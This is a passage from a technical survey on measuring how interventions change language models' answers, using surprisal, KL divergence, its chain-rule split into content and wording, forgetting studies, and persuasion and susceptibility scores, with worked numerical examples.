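When the number of false rules went from one to two, the share of pairs in which the correct solution won rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of probability stayed almost the same (47.9% and 47.8%). An intervention that spreads a model's wrong answers over more alternatives could likewise raise the win rate without increasing the correct answer's share of probability. Counting all the plausible wrong answers avoids this problem, but Krestnikov could list them exactly only because a program had generated the errors, and this is rarely possible for real questions.

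### One answer in many wordings

A model can also split the right answer's probability among several wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what to use to submerge oneself in water, with options including "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model may get this question wrong because it puts most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options, and leaves less for "Whirlpool bath" than for "Puddle".

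Their correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability after a short generic prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log_2\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The score measures how much more probable the question makes the answer, so it doesn't penalise an answer for being a rare phrase. For "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". Dividing each probability by the phrase's probability after "because" alone reversed the order. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the score came first or joint first on 62% to 87% of the datasets. It did badly on some others, such as HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right ending for a passage. The largest GPT-3 got 54% of HellaSwag right with this score and 77% with the average log-probability per token.

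Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, object that dividing by a generic probability does not directly solve the problem. It introduces a new bias, because an answer that suits many questions gets a lower score. The ideal would be to add up the probabilities of all the wordings $G_y$ that mean the same as $y$:

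$$P(G_y\mid x) = \sum_{z\in G_y} P(z\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every wording, but the missing ones can't change which option ranks first if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the second would reach only 0.45 even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to its synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) and found that competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of their predictions when the prompt included the options and two worked examples. For the strongest of these models, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered accuracy.

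Their experiments also show that the probability of the right answer can mislead when it is the only measure of an intervention. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, showing the model the options without the question raised the total probability on those options from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. The options gave the model the wording, and the question helped it choose among them. Fine-tuning on short factual answers could likewise lower the surprisal of every right answer just by teaching the model to reply briefly. A fall in the right answer's surprisal is better evidence of new knowledge if wrong answers in the same format don't also become more probable.

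Janeiro and colleagues tested the corrections on two models that should know the same things. They trained one on English text and the other on a Spanish translation of it, with matched settings. On ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points when answers were scored by total log-probability. Dividing by the number of tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points, and a correction like that of Holtzman and colleagues narrowed it only to 4.4. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored almost the same (33.1% against 33.2%). Translation may have lost some content, so the models' knowledge may differ, but the similar scores on written answers suggest that most of the gap came from the scoring method.

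The paper's own method, ParaEval, has another model write five paraphrases of every option and scores each option by its most probable wording. It uses the maximum because it is meant to test whether the model has the fact in any form. For a before-and-after comparison, adding up the probabilities of the wordings is safer. Suppose a model names the right town with probability 0.9, nearly always as a bare name, and an intervention splits that probability equally between the bare name and a full sentence. The probability of the best single wording falls from almost 0.9 to 0.45, which looks like a loss of nearly 1 bit, while the sum remains 0.9.

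The sum is unreliable if the list of wordings is poor. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) offers a more flexible way to write such a list. The researcher states a logical condition on the model's predictions, using "and", "or" and "if", then uses the token probabilities to calculate the probability that the condition holds.

### Curves over ordered answers

Some answers have a natural order, such as ratings from 1 to 5. If a correction should change the model's rating of a hotel from two stars to five, accuracy counts the answer as wrong whether the model stays at two or moves to four. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) instead measures the surprisal of every rating on the scale. The rating with the lowest surprisal is the one the model prefers. To measure how undecided the model is, Katz scales the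 ratings' probabilities to sum to 1 and calculates their entropy.

Katz tested four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the models rated how causal a statement was, the surprisal curves for heavy rain causing a flood mostly fell steadily toward the causal end of the scale. The curves for "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which states only a correlation, tended to be lowest in the middle. Added context also moved the curves. For how technological a virus was, the most likely rating from the 14-billion-parameter models was 1 out of 9 when the sentence said only that a virus had been detected, and 9 when it mentioned a computer virus and corrupted files.

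A curve can have a pronounced low point at the wrong rating. The smallest model, for example, rated a software bug wrongly with low entropy. Across 90 words, its preferred ratings differed from the expected ones by an average of 3.0 points, compared with about 1.4 for the two largest models, though a single researcher chose the expected ratings. Ordinary fine-tuning may also distort the curves. In 30 pairs of figurative and literal statements, the 14-billion-parameter base model rated the figurative one as more metaphorical 95% of the time on a five-point scale, while its instruction-tuned version did so 67% of the time. Katz suggests that the tuning biased how the model responds, which would change its answers without removing knowledge.

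Dividing each rating's probability by the total for the scale can hide the effect of an intervention that teaches refusal. If the probability of giving any rating falls from 0.99 to 0.01 but the proportions among the ratings stay the same, the rescaled probabilities and their entropy do not change. The researcher should therefore report the total as well.

### How far surprisal depends on the model

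A word's surprisal depends on the model used to compute it. Psychologists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, and they often treat one language model as a substitute for another. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested this practice by comparing three models of similar size. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the two models reached them differently. The researchers converted each layer's hidden states into word probabilities. Likely words gained probability gradually in Pythia, while in GPT-2 and the third model, RoBERTa, much of the change came at the last layer.

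These are small, old models, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues concede that the differences are not very surprising. Still, the result means that equal surprisal before and after an intervention isn't enough to show that the model computes the answer in the same way.

They also point out that models predict tokens, which are often only parts of words, and that accounting for word boundaries changes what surprisal measures. For instance, the probability of a token for "Sydney" may include replies that continue to "Sydneysiders". This matters little when comparing two versions of one model that divide text into the same tokens, but it makes a 2-bit rise in one model harder to compare with a 2-bit rise in an unrelated model.

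*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes a more radical objection to the use of surprisal in psychology. It argues that a language model could be constructed whose surprisal reproduces any pattern of reading difficulty, so the theory predicts nothing until something outside it determines which model to use. This objection doesn't apply to interventions, because the model is the thing being studied and is therefore specified from the start. Its surprisal describes that model, whether or not it also reveals anything about human readers.

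### Accuracy and surprisal in the invented countries

In the example with the invented countries, the original model names the right town with probability 0.9 and answers with a bare name 95% of the time. The table gives the value of each measure for the original model and after each intervention. Accuracy here is the share of greedily decoded answers that name the right town in either wording, and the log-odds compare the two towns' bare names.

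| Model | Accuracy | Surprisal, both wordings | Surprisal, bare name only | Log-odds, right town against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.15 bits | 0.23 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Rewording | 100% | 0.15 bits | 4.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Suppression | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Removal | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Reversal | 0% | 3.32 bits | 3.40 bits | −3.17 bits |

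A researcher who scored only the bare name would conclude that rewording had done the most damage. The reworded model gives the bare name of the right town a probability of only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.47 bits, even though it knows as much as before. Counting the full sentence as well brings the surprisal back to 0.15 bits. The log-odds avoid the error without a list of wordings, because rewording makes the bare names of both towns rarer in the same proportion. This works only because the wording in this example doesn't depend on the town. Exact match has the same problem as scoring only the bare name, since the reworded model scores 0% if "A" is the only accepted answer.

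The 50% accuracy after suppression and removal depends on an exact tie. Both towns have a probability of 0.5, so greedy decoding picks the right one half the time. If suppression had left the right town at 0.51, accuracy would still be 100%, and surprisal would be 0.97 bits.

Suppression and removal have the same value in every column because their answers are identical. The reversed model has the lowest accuracy and, over both wordings, the highest surprisal. But anyone who knew about the reversal could take the opposite of each answer and be right 90% of the time.

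### Surprise at an observation and change in belief

The figure for the reworded model is large because surprisal measures how improbable an observation is. A very improbable observation can still give an observer little reason to change their mind.

Suppose an observer holds several hypotheses $z$ with probabilities $p(z)$ and then observes $w$. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities are $p(z\mid w) = p(z)\,p(w\mid z)/p(w)$. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones measures the change in belief. Hoover (2024), in *The Cost of Information*, a thesis on how people process language, splits surprisal into this change and a remainder. Dividing Bayes' rule by $p(z)$, taking logarithms and averaging over the new beliefs gives

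$$D\big(p(z\mid w)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big) = \sum_z p(z\mid w)\log_2\frac{p(w\mid z)}{p(w)} = s(w) - R(w)$$

$$\text{where}\quad R(w) = -\sum_z p(z\mid w)\log_2 p(w\mid z)$$

The remainder $R(w)$ is the average surprisal that the observation would still have for somebody who already held the new beliefs. It can't be negative, so the change in belief is never larger than the surprisal.

The two are equal when each hypothesis either predicts the observation with certainty, $p(w\mid z)=1$, or excludes it, $p(w\mid z)=0$. The excluded hypotheses end up with probability zero and drop out of the sum. Each of the others contributes $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the remainder is zero.

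In an example from Hoover, the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/4, and an observation rules out all the others. Belief in the true hypothesis rises to 1, a change of 2 bits. If the observation was certain under that hypothesis, the observation's surprisal is also 2 bits. If the observation had a probability of only 1/8 under that hypothesis, its surprisal is $-\log_2(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18) = 5$ bits, but the change in belief is still 2 bits.

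White noise can have high surprisal without changing a viewer's beliefs at all. Suppose a screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and a viewer wonders whether the aerial is broken or the transmitter is off. Every frame has a surprisal of 1,000 bits. But both hypotheses give every frame the same probability, so the viewer's beliefs don't change, and all 1,000 bits are remainder. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. The result of each throw is improbable, but the observer learns nothing from it.

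How much an observer's beliefs change depends on which hypotheses the observer is considering. If the viewer had been trying to guess the exact frame, each hypothesis would permit one frame and exclude the rest, and the change in belief would be the full 1,000 bits. Change in belief can also understate an observation's importance. Wang and colleagues note that after a great deal of data, one new observation barely changes an observer's beliefs, even when it is a rare and meaningful anomaly.

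Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters for people. *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a reading experiment with typing errors in which reading times followed the size of the change in belief rather than surprisal. A misspelled word is very improbable, but a reader who recognises it learns nothing unusual about the meaning.

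The reworded model's replies have the same structure. Reading the bare name of the right town changes a reader's belief about which town the model will name by 0.15 bits, both before and after the rewording. The remainder of the surprisal is 0.07 bits in the original model and 4.32 bits in the reworded one. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that name the same town removes that remainder.

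The surprisal of text added to a prompt is also distinct from its effect on the model's answers. A string of random characters has very high surprisal but may barely change the answers, while an ordinary sentence about a capital city may reverse them. To measure that effect, a researcher has to compare the answer distributions with and without the text.

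## Measuring the whole answer distribution: KL divergence

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the answers, so unlike the surprisal of the right answer, it registers a shift among the wrong ones, for example from Sydney to Melbourne. But it measures only the size of the change, not whether the intervention damaged the model's knowledge or repaired it. A drop from 90% to 10% in how often the model names the right town can give the same KL divergence as a rise from 10% to 90%.

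### The order of the two models

KL divergence averages over the answers of whichever model comes first. If $P$ is the original model and $Q$ is the changed one, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ averages over the original model's answers, so it is high when the changed model has almost stopped giving an answer that used to be common. $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ averages over the changed model's answers, so it is high when that model often gives an answer that used to be rare.

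Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of an answer from 1/2 to 1/1,000, and one other answer has the remaining probability both before and after. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is then 3.98 bits, and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.99 bits. If an intervention instead raises the probability of a refusal from 1/1,000 to 1/2, the two values swap. Putting the original model first is therefore better for detecting old answers that have disappeared, and putting the changed model first is better for detecting unwanted new ones. Many papers call the two orders "forward" and "reverse". In work on forgetting, "forward" usually means that the original model comes first, but in work on training it means that the distribution the model should imitate comes first.

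$D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite if the changed model gives zero probability to any output the original model could produce. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but common sampling settings do, as Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. Top-k and nucleus sampling discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Researchers therefore need to compute KL divergence from each model's full probabilities, even if users only see text sampled with those settings.

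### Prompts, positions and samples

KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it, so it makes sense to average it separately over the target questions, neighbouring facts that should stay the same, and unrelated prompts. A single average would mix the intended change with the side effects. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for testing old tasks directly. Keeping a model close to its earlier version on an old task's prompts limits how much performance it can lose on that task, but keeping it close on the new task's prompts does so only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

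A reply usually has many tokens, and the model computes a new distribution at each one. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, their logarithms add up, and the KL divergence between whole replies is a sum over positions:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t D\big(P(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}$ is the average over replies written by the original model. This gives a procedure:

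1. Sample replies from the model that comes first in the divergence.
2. Run both models over each reply and record their next-token distributions at every position.
3. Compute the KL divergence at each position and add up the results.
4. Average over the replies, and then over the prompts in each group.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the original model generated the replies, the token-by-token KL divergence from the original model to the changed one, summed over each reply, equals the divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies, in expectation. If people wrote the replies, the sum still measures a difference between the models, but on text that neither model might ever generate.

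Some researchers report the average per token instead of the sum. This makes short and long replies easier to compare, but it can hide a change in a fact. If an intervention causes a divergence of 2.5 bits at the token that names the capital and none at the other 99 tokens, the average is 0.025 bits.

Looking at only one position can be just as misleading. In the example with the invented countries, the reworded model nearly always begins its reply with "The" instead of the town's name, and all of its divergence from the original falls on that first token. Once both models have written "The capital is", they give the right town the same probability of 0.9, and the divergence at that position is zero. A researcher can therefore start both models' replies with the same words and compare only what comes next. But this can also bypass a refusal, and the result then describes an answer the model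 would not have given on its own.

KL divergence is never negative, so random differences between two models add up instead of cancelling out. Almost any further training produces some divergence. The divergence after a sham intervention shows how much to expect from training alone.

### When only the most likely tokens are visible

Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only the few most probable tokens at each position. *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) combines the tokens visible before and after the intervention into one list and adds an "other" token. For each distribution, it then divides the missing probability equally among the listed tokens that were not visible in that distribution.

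This method works poorly when an intervention has made an answer very rare. Suppose the top two tokens are Canberra (0.6) and Sydney (0.3) before an intervention, and Sydney (0.7) and Melbourne (0.2) afterwards. Canberra is no longer in the top two, so the method assigns it half of the missing 0.1. It estimates Melbourne's probability before the intervention in the same way, which gives a $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ of 1.68 bits. If Canberra's true probability has fallen to 0.001, and the estimates for the original model happen to be right, the correct figure is 5.02 bits. The method can't distinguish an answer that has slipped to third place from one that has almost vanished, a distinction central to any claim that the intervention removed the answer.

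### Separating content from wording

The divergence between whole replies mixes changes in what the model claims with changes in how it phrases the claim. To separate them, sort the replies into groups so that each reply $y$ belongs to one group $c$ and all the replies in a group make the same claim. The probability of a reply is then the probability of its group times its probability within the group, $P(y) = P(c)\,P(y\mid c)$, and likewise for $Q$. Putting this into the definition gives

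$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c\sum_{y\in c} Q(y)\left[\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)} + \log_2\frac{Q(y\mid c)}{P(y\mid c)}\right]$$

The first logarithm is the same for every reply in a group, so the replies' probabilities add up to $Q(c)$. In the second part, $Q(y)$ is $Q(c)\,Q(y\mid c)$. The result is the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \underbrace{\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_c Q(c)\; D\big(Q(\cdot\mid c)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid c)\big)}_{\text{wording}}$$

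The content part compares how often the two models make each claim. The wording part compares how they phrase each claim, averaged over the claims the changed model makes. Neither part can be negative, so the content part is never larger than the total.

For the invented countries there are two claims, one for each town, and two wordings of each. The reworded model names the towns as often as before, so its content part is zero. Within each town, it has exchanged the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, which gives

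$$0.95\log_2\tfrac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\log_2\tfrac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.9\log_2 19 = 3.82 \text{ bits}$$

Suppression and removal change the towns' probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each without changing the wording, so the KL divergence is $0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.74$ bits. The last column of the table gives the total with the original model first.

| Model | $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, changed model first | Content part | Wording part | $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, original model first |
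|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 3.82 bits | 0 | 3.82 bits | 3.82 bits |
| Reversal | 2.54 bits | 2.54 bits | 0 | 2.54 bits |
| Suppression | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Removal | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Rewording is the only intervention that changed no knowledge, but it has the largest total divergence, about five times that of removal. Ranking the four interventions by total divergence would nearly reverse their order by damage. The content part of the divergence corrects the figure for rewording, but it is still higher for reversal than for removal, even though the reversed answers still depend on the right town. Like accuracy and surprisal, the content part can't distinguish suppression from removal.

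The split between wording and content depends on how well the answers are sorted into groups. Suppose a grading program recognises bare names but puts every full sentence into a third group, "no answer". The reworded model then appears to have stopped answering, and the whole 3.82 bits moves from the wording part to the content part. Groups can also be too broad. If the only groups are "right" and "wrong", a shift from Sydney to Melbourne counts as a change of wording.

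Pimentel and colleagues apply the same chain rule to groups that a program forms by clustering the vectors a language model computes for each text. Shuffling a text's sentences noticeably changed its cluster, but deleting every "a" and "the" had little effect. The clusters are therefore useful for judging the overall quality of generated text, but they may not separate replies that name Canberra from otherwise identical replies that name Sydney. For a test of facts, it is safer to define the groups by the claim each reply makes.

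### Restyling by alignment training

Alignment training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. It changes a model's replies a great deal, but some researchers have suggested that most of the change is style. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* by limiting which part of the model could change. They froze all the layers of the raw version of Llama 2 and trained only an addition to the final matrix, which produces the logits. The training minimised the KL divergence of the official chat version from the altered model at each token. Because the layers that process the question were frozen, any improvement had to come from choosing different tokens using the same kind of computation.

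The new final matrix alone eliminated the unsafe and toxic replies in the tests. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat version's improvement on school maths problems and 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, maths accuracy was 3.7% for the raw version, 14.0% with the new matrix and 23.0% for the chat version.

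The researchers also plotted the KL divergence at each position in 100 test samples. The raw and chat versions differed most in roughly the first ten tokens. The new matrix brought the divergence close to zero there but left a gap at later positions. On a problem asking for the total price of several boxes of pastries, the raw model added up three prices without multiplying by the number of boxes. With the new matrix, the model began "To find the total cost", set out the right steps, and then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat version correctly got 694.

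In this experiment, "superficial" covers everything that a new final matrix can do, including more than changes of wording. The matrix alone could produce refusals, which differ in content from answers, and it could presumably also lower the score of one city's name and raise another's. Style can also affect accuracy, because a model that writes out its steps can use them when it computes the next token. Training in layout may therefore let it solve problems that it previously got wrong. The experiment separates changes by their location in the model, whereas the chain rule separates them by what the replies claim, so the two methods can classify the same intervention differently. The result is still a reason not to treat higher accuracy after alignment training as evidence of new facts.

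### Whether supplying a fact changes the answers

KL divergence can also measure what a single model knows. Pezeshkpour proposed that a model knows a fact if supplying the fact leaves its answer distribution unchanged. For example, a researcher records the distribution for "Barack Obama is married to ...", supplies the fact, and records the distribution again. The researcher can supply the fact by adding "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama" to the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on that sentence. By this measure, a KL divergence near zero means that the model already knew the fact.

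Pezeshkpour also tried measuring the change in entropy. Unlike KL divergence, this change is zero when a model becomes as certain of the right name as it was of a wrong one.

To test these measures, Pezeshkpour took facts that two older models, BERT and T5, did not know, and fine-tuned the models on sentences with different numbers of words missing. One sentence was complete ("John is married to Niki"), the next lacked a word ("Mark married to Emma"), and so on until only a name was left. The models should know a fact better if they had trained on a fuller sentence. Pezeshkpour then used each measure to pick the better-known fact from a pair. An alternative measure used only the right answer's rank among the model's predictions.

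| Measure | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer | 51.6% | 30.9% |
| Change in entropy | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| KL divergence | 74.5% | 67.8% |

KL divergence and entropy both did much better than ranking, but KL divergence beat entropy by only 2.3 points for BERT and 1.4 for T5. The test also assumes that a model learns more from a fuller sentence, because nobody could independently check how well the models knew each fact.

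The more serious problem is that a model that ignores new information would also seem to know everything. If a model is certain that Sydney is Australia's capital and disregards a sentence saying otherwise, its distribution doesn't move and it gets a perfect score. Conversely, a model that knows the capital but copies the style of the supplied sentence will shift probability from one wording to another and appear ignorant. A low score is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the original answer was right and the model changes its answers when given facts it could not have known.

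A practical application gave mixed results. Pezeshkpour had InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, write paragraphs about well-known people and places, and expected higher divergence on facts the model got wrong. For places of birth, the average divergence was 2.50 for facts it got wrong and 1.34 for facts it got right. For capitals, the averages were 1.68 for facts it got wrong and 1.74 for facts it got right, so the measure did not separate the two groups.

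The formula printed in the paper, $-\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$, has a stray minus sign that would make every score zero or negative. The reported scores are positive, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. The correct formula for a reimplementation is $\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, use the same idea for training. If a model already has the knowledge in a document, its answers with and without the document should be similar. Their method trains the model to make the same predictions without the earlier part of a document as it made with it. The distribution with the document is the first argument of their KL divergence and the second of Pezeshkpour's, so the two give the same model different scores.

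### What KL divergence predicts about forgetting

Teaching a model something new often lowers its performance on older tasks, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. For an old task that the original model has fully learned, KL divergence gives the loss exactly. If the original model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers, the rise in average surprisal after an intervention is

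$$\sum_y P(y)\big[-\log_2 Q(y)\big] - \sum_y P(y)\big[-\log_2 P(y)\big] = D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

as *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. On questions that the original model got wrong, the equality fails, and a divergence may reflect an improvement. The same paper separates the loss of knowledge, measured on new examples, from the loss of memorised training examples, and finds that one can rise while the other falls.

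Nobody can test every old task, so it would be useful if a measurement on the *new* task predicted the damage elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report such a relationship in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with different settings, on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. Some learned from worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Forgetting was measured as the fall in accuracy on unrelated tests. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less.

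To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Further training on the digits alone then made the network worse at recognising clothes. The KL divergence on the digit task, with the original network first, predicted this forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Reversing the order gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or hidden activations had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

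The researchers also tested this explanation directly. Because many labellings were equally correct, they could calculate the one closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answer distribution it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself. The relationship was weaker in the language models ($R^2$ = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

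Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but their data fit the KL explanation less well. They trained two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on three tasks with three methods and estimated each KL divergence from 100 examples. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a linear fit). Reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. The other two methods were supervised, one using the model's own correct answers and the other using a larger model's. Of these two, the method with the larger divergence caused *less* forgetting in four of the six comparisons. For example, when Llama was trained on exam questions, using its own answers produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points, while using the larger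 model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points.

In both papers, a very small divergence on the new task goes with little forgetting. Their results differ on whether the size of a larger divergence indicates how much the model forgets. The divergences in *Retaining by Doing* ranged from 0.4 to 1,255, with by far the highest on an arithmetic task, so its overall correlation partly reflects differences between tasks. The figures from both papers are better support for using KL divergence to compare runs on the same task than for a general rule that converts bits to lost accuracy.

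Part of the explanation may lie in what each training method penalises. As *Retaining by Doing* explains, supervised training minimises the divergence with the target distribution first, so the model has to cover every answer in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model minimises the divergence in the opposite order, which penalises answers outside the target but allows the model to omit some of the target's answers. In a simulation with a single bell-shaped distribution, the second method forgot more, as one might expect, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old data against 0.64 for the first. But when the starting distribution had two peaks, the second method moved one peak to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while the first lost 0.12 of its overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026)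 proves a related result for a mixture of an old and a new distribution: the best solution under the second order keeps the old component's correct share.

None of these studies divided the divergence into content and wording before relating it to forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they sort replies into successful and unsuccessful ones and apply the chain rule to the divergence. For a given success rate, the divergence is smallest when the model changes only how often it succeeds and the replies within each group keep their old relative proportions. Any divergence above that minimum comes from favoring particular replies within a group, such as those with one format or style of reasoning among many that work.

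Their experiments compared reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate, token by token, a copy of itself that is given extra information such as a solution. One self-distilled model reached 56.4% on a maths competition test, but fell to 34.4% after learning three further subjects. The model trained by reinforcement learning started lower and kept its gains better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the excess divergence explains the difference, but they assume in their proof that more divergence causes more forgetting. It is therefore still unclear whether a change in format alone damages what a model knows.

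It is also unclear how much of this forgetting concerns facts. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in test scores may partly reflect a mismatch in format. They therefore compared the trained models' hidden states on Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, where 1 would mean no change. So the supervised models had changed internally as well, though this doesn't establish which facts they lost. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new documents did the most harm to instruction following, maths and coding, which the models had acquired late in training. Scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model did little to prevent the losses.

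### Limits on side effects

Researchers who steer models or edit their hidden states often set a maximum KL divergence on unrelated prompts. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched hidden states for directions that control whether a model calls a simple statement true or false. They tested each direction by deleting it from the hidden states at every layer, which should turn a correct "Yes" into a "No". To check for side effects, they ran 200 ordinary requests, such as summarizing and rewriting, that were unlikely to involve disputed facts. They rejected any direction with a divergence above 0.1, a limit taken from earlier work on refusals. The average divergence ranged from 0.026 to 0.045 across four models.

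These figures are good evidence that the deletions didn't disrupt the models generally, but a divergence below 0.1 can still change a model's answer. Assuming the limit is in nats, the usual unit in such software, an answer's probability could fall from 0.6 to 0.4 with a divergence of only 0.08. With two possible answers, that would reverse the model's greedy choice. An average can also hide a severe failure on a few prompts. If 199 of the 200 replies were unaffected and one had a divergence of 9 nats, the average would be 0.045, the same as the highest figure in the study. Reporting the largest values alongside the average would reveal such failures.

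The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion, because the divergence on requests for summaries reveals little about facts close to the target. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures the divergence on the tasks a model is supposed to retain, and compares it with how well training has preserved the internal circuits that perform them. Checking an edit to a model's answer about Australia's capital would likewise require questions about Australia's largest city, its parliament and the capital of New Zealand.

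## Measuring how far context moves the answer

A user can change a model's answer without changing its weights by putting text in front of the question. Some texts shift the answer more than others, and some answers are easier to shift. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses KL divergence to give each text a persuasion score and each question a susceptibility score. The susceptibility score is the mutual information between the text and the answer.

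### Persuasion and susceptibility

Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the context (the added text) and $A$ the answer. The *persuasion score* of a context is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)} = D\big(p(A\mid c,q)\,\big\|\,p(A\mid q)\big)$$

*Susceptibility* is the average persuasion score over the contexts that a user might add. Since mutual information is an average KL divergence of this kind, susceptibility is the mutual information between context and answer:

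$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q) = I(C;A\mid q)$$

Susceptibility is 0 if the answer distribution is the same for every context. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the answer, when the context completely determines the answer.

It is easy to read $p(A\mid q)$ as the model's answer to the bare question. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, for instance, describe the persuasion score as comparing the answers before and after the context. But in the formula, $p(A\mid q)$ is an average over contexts:

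$$p(a\mid q) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(a\mid c,q)$$

Pezeshkpour's measure, by contrast, really does compare the answers before and after supplying a fact.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that without context, a model gives Canberra a probability of 3/4 and Sydney 1/4. A user then adds one of two sentences, each half the time.

| Text before the question | Canberra | Sydney | Persuasion score | KL divergence from the answer without context |
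|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.19 bits | 0.79 bits |
| "The capital of Peru is Lima." | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 bits | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.19 bits | 0.40 bits |

The sentence about Peru does not change the model's answer distribution, yet it gets the same persuasion score as the false sentence about Australia, because the distributions for the two sentences are equally far from their average. If a second false sentence about Australia with the same effect as the first replaces the Peru sentence, the average becomes 1/4 for Canberra and 3/4 for Sydney. Both persuasion scores and the susceptibility then fall to 0, even though each sentence reverses the model's preference.

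If $p_0$ is the answer distribution without context, the two baselines are related by

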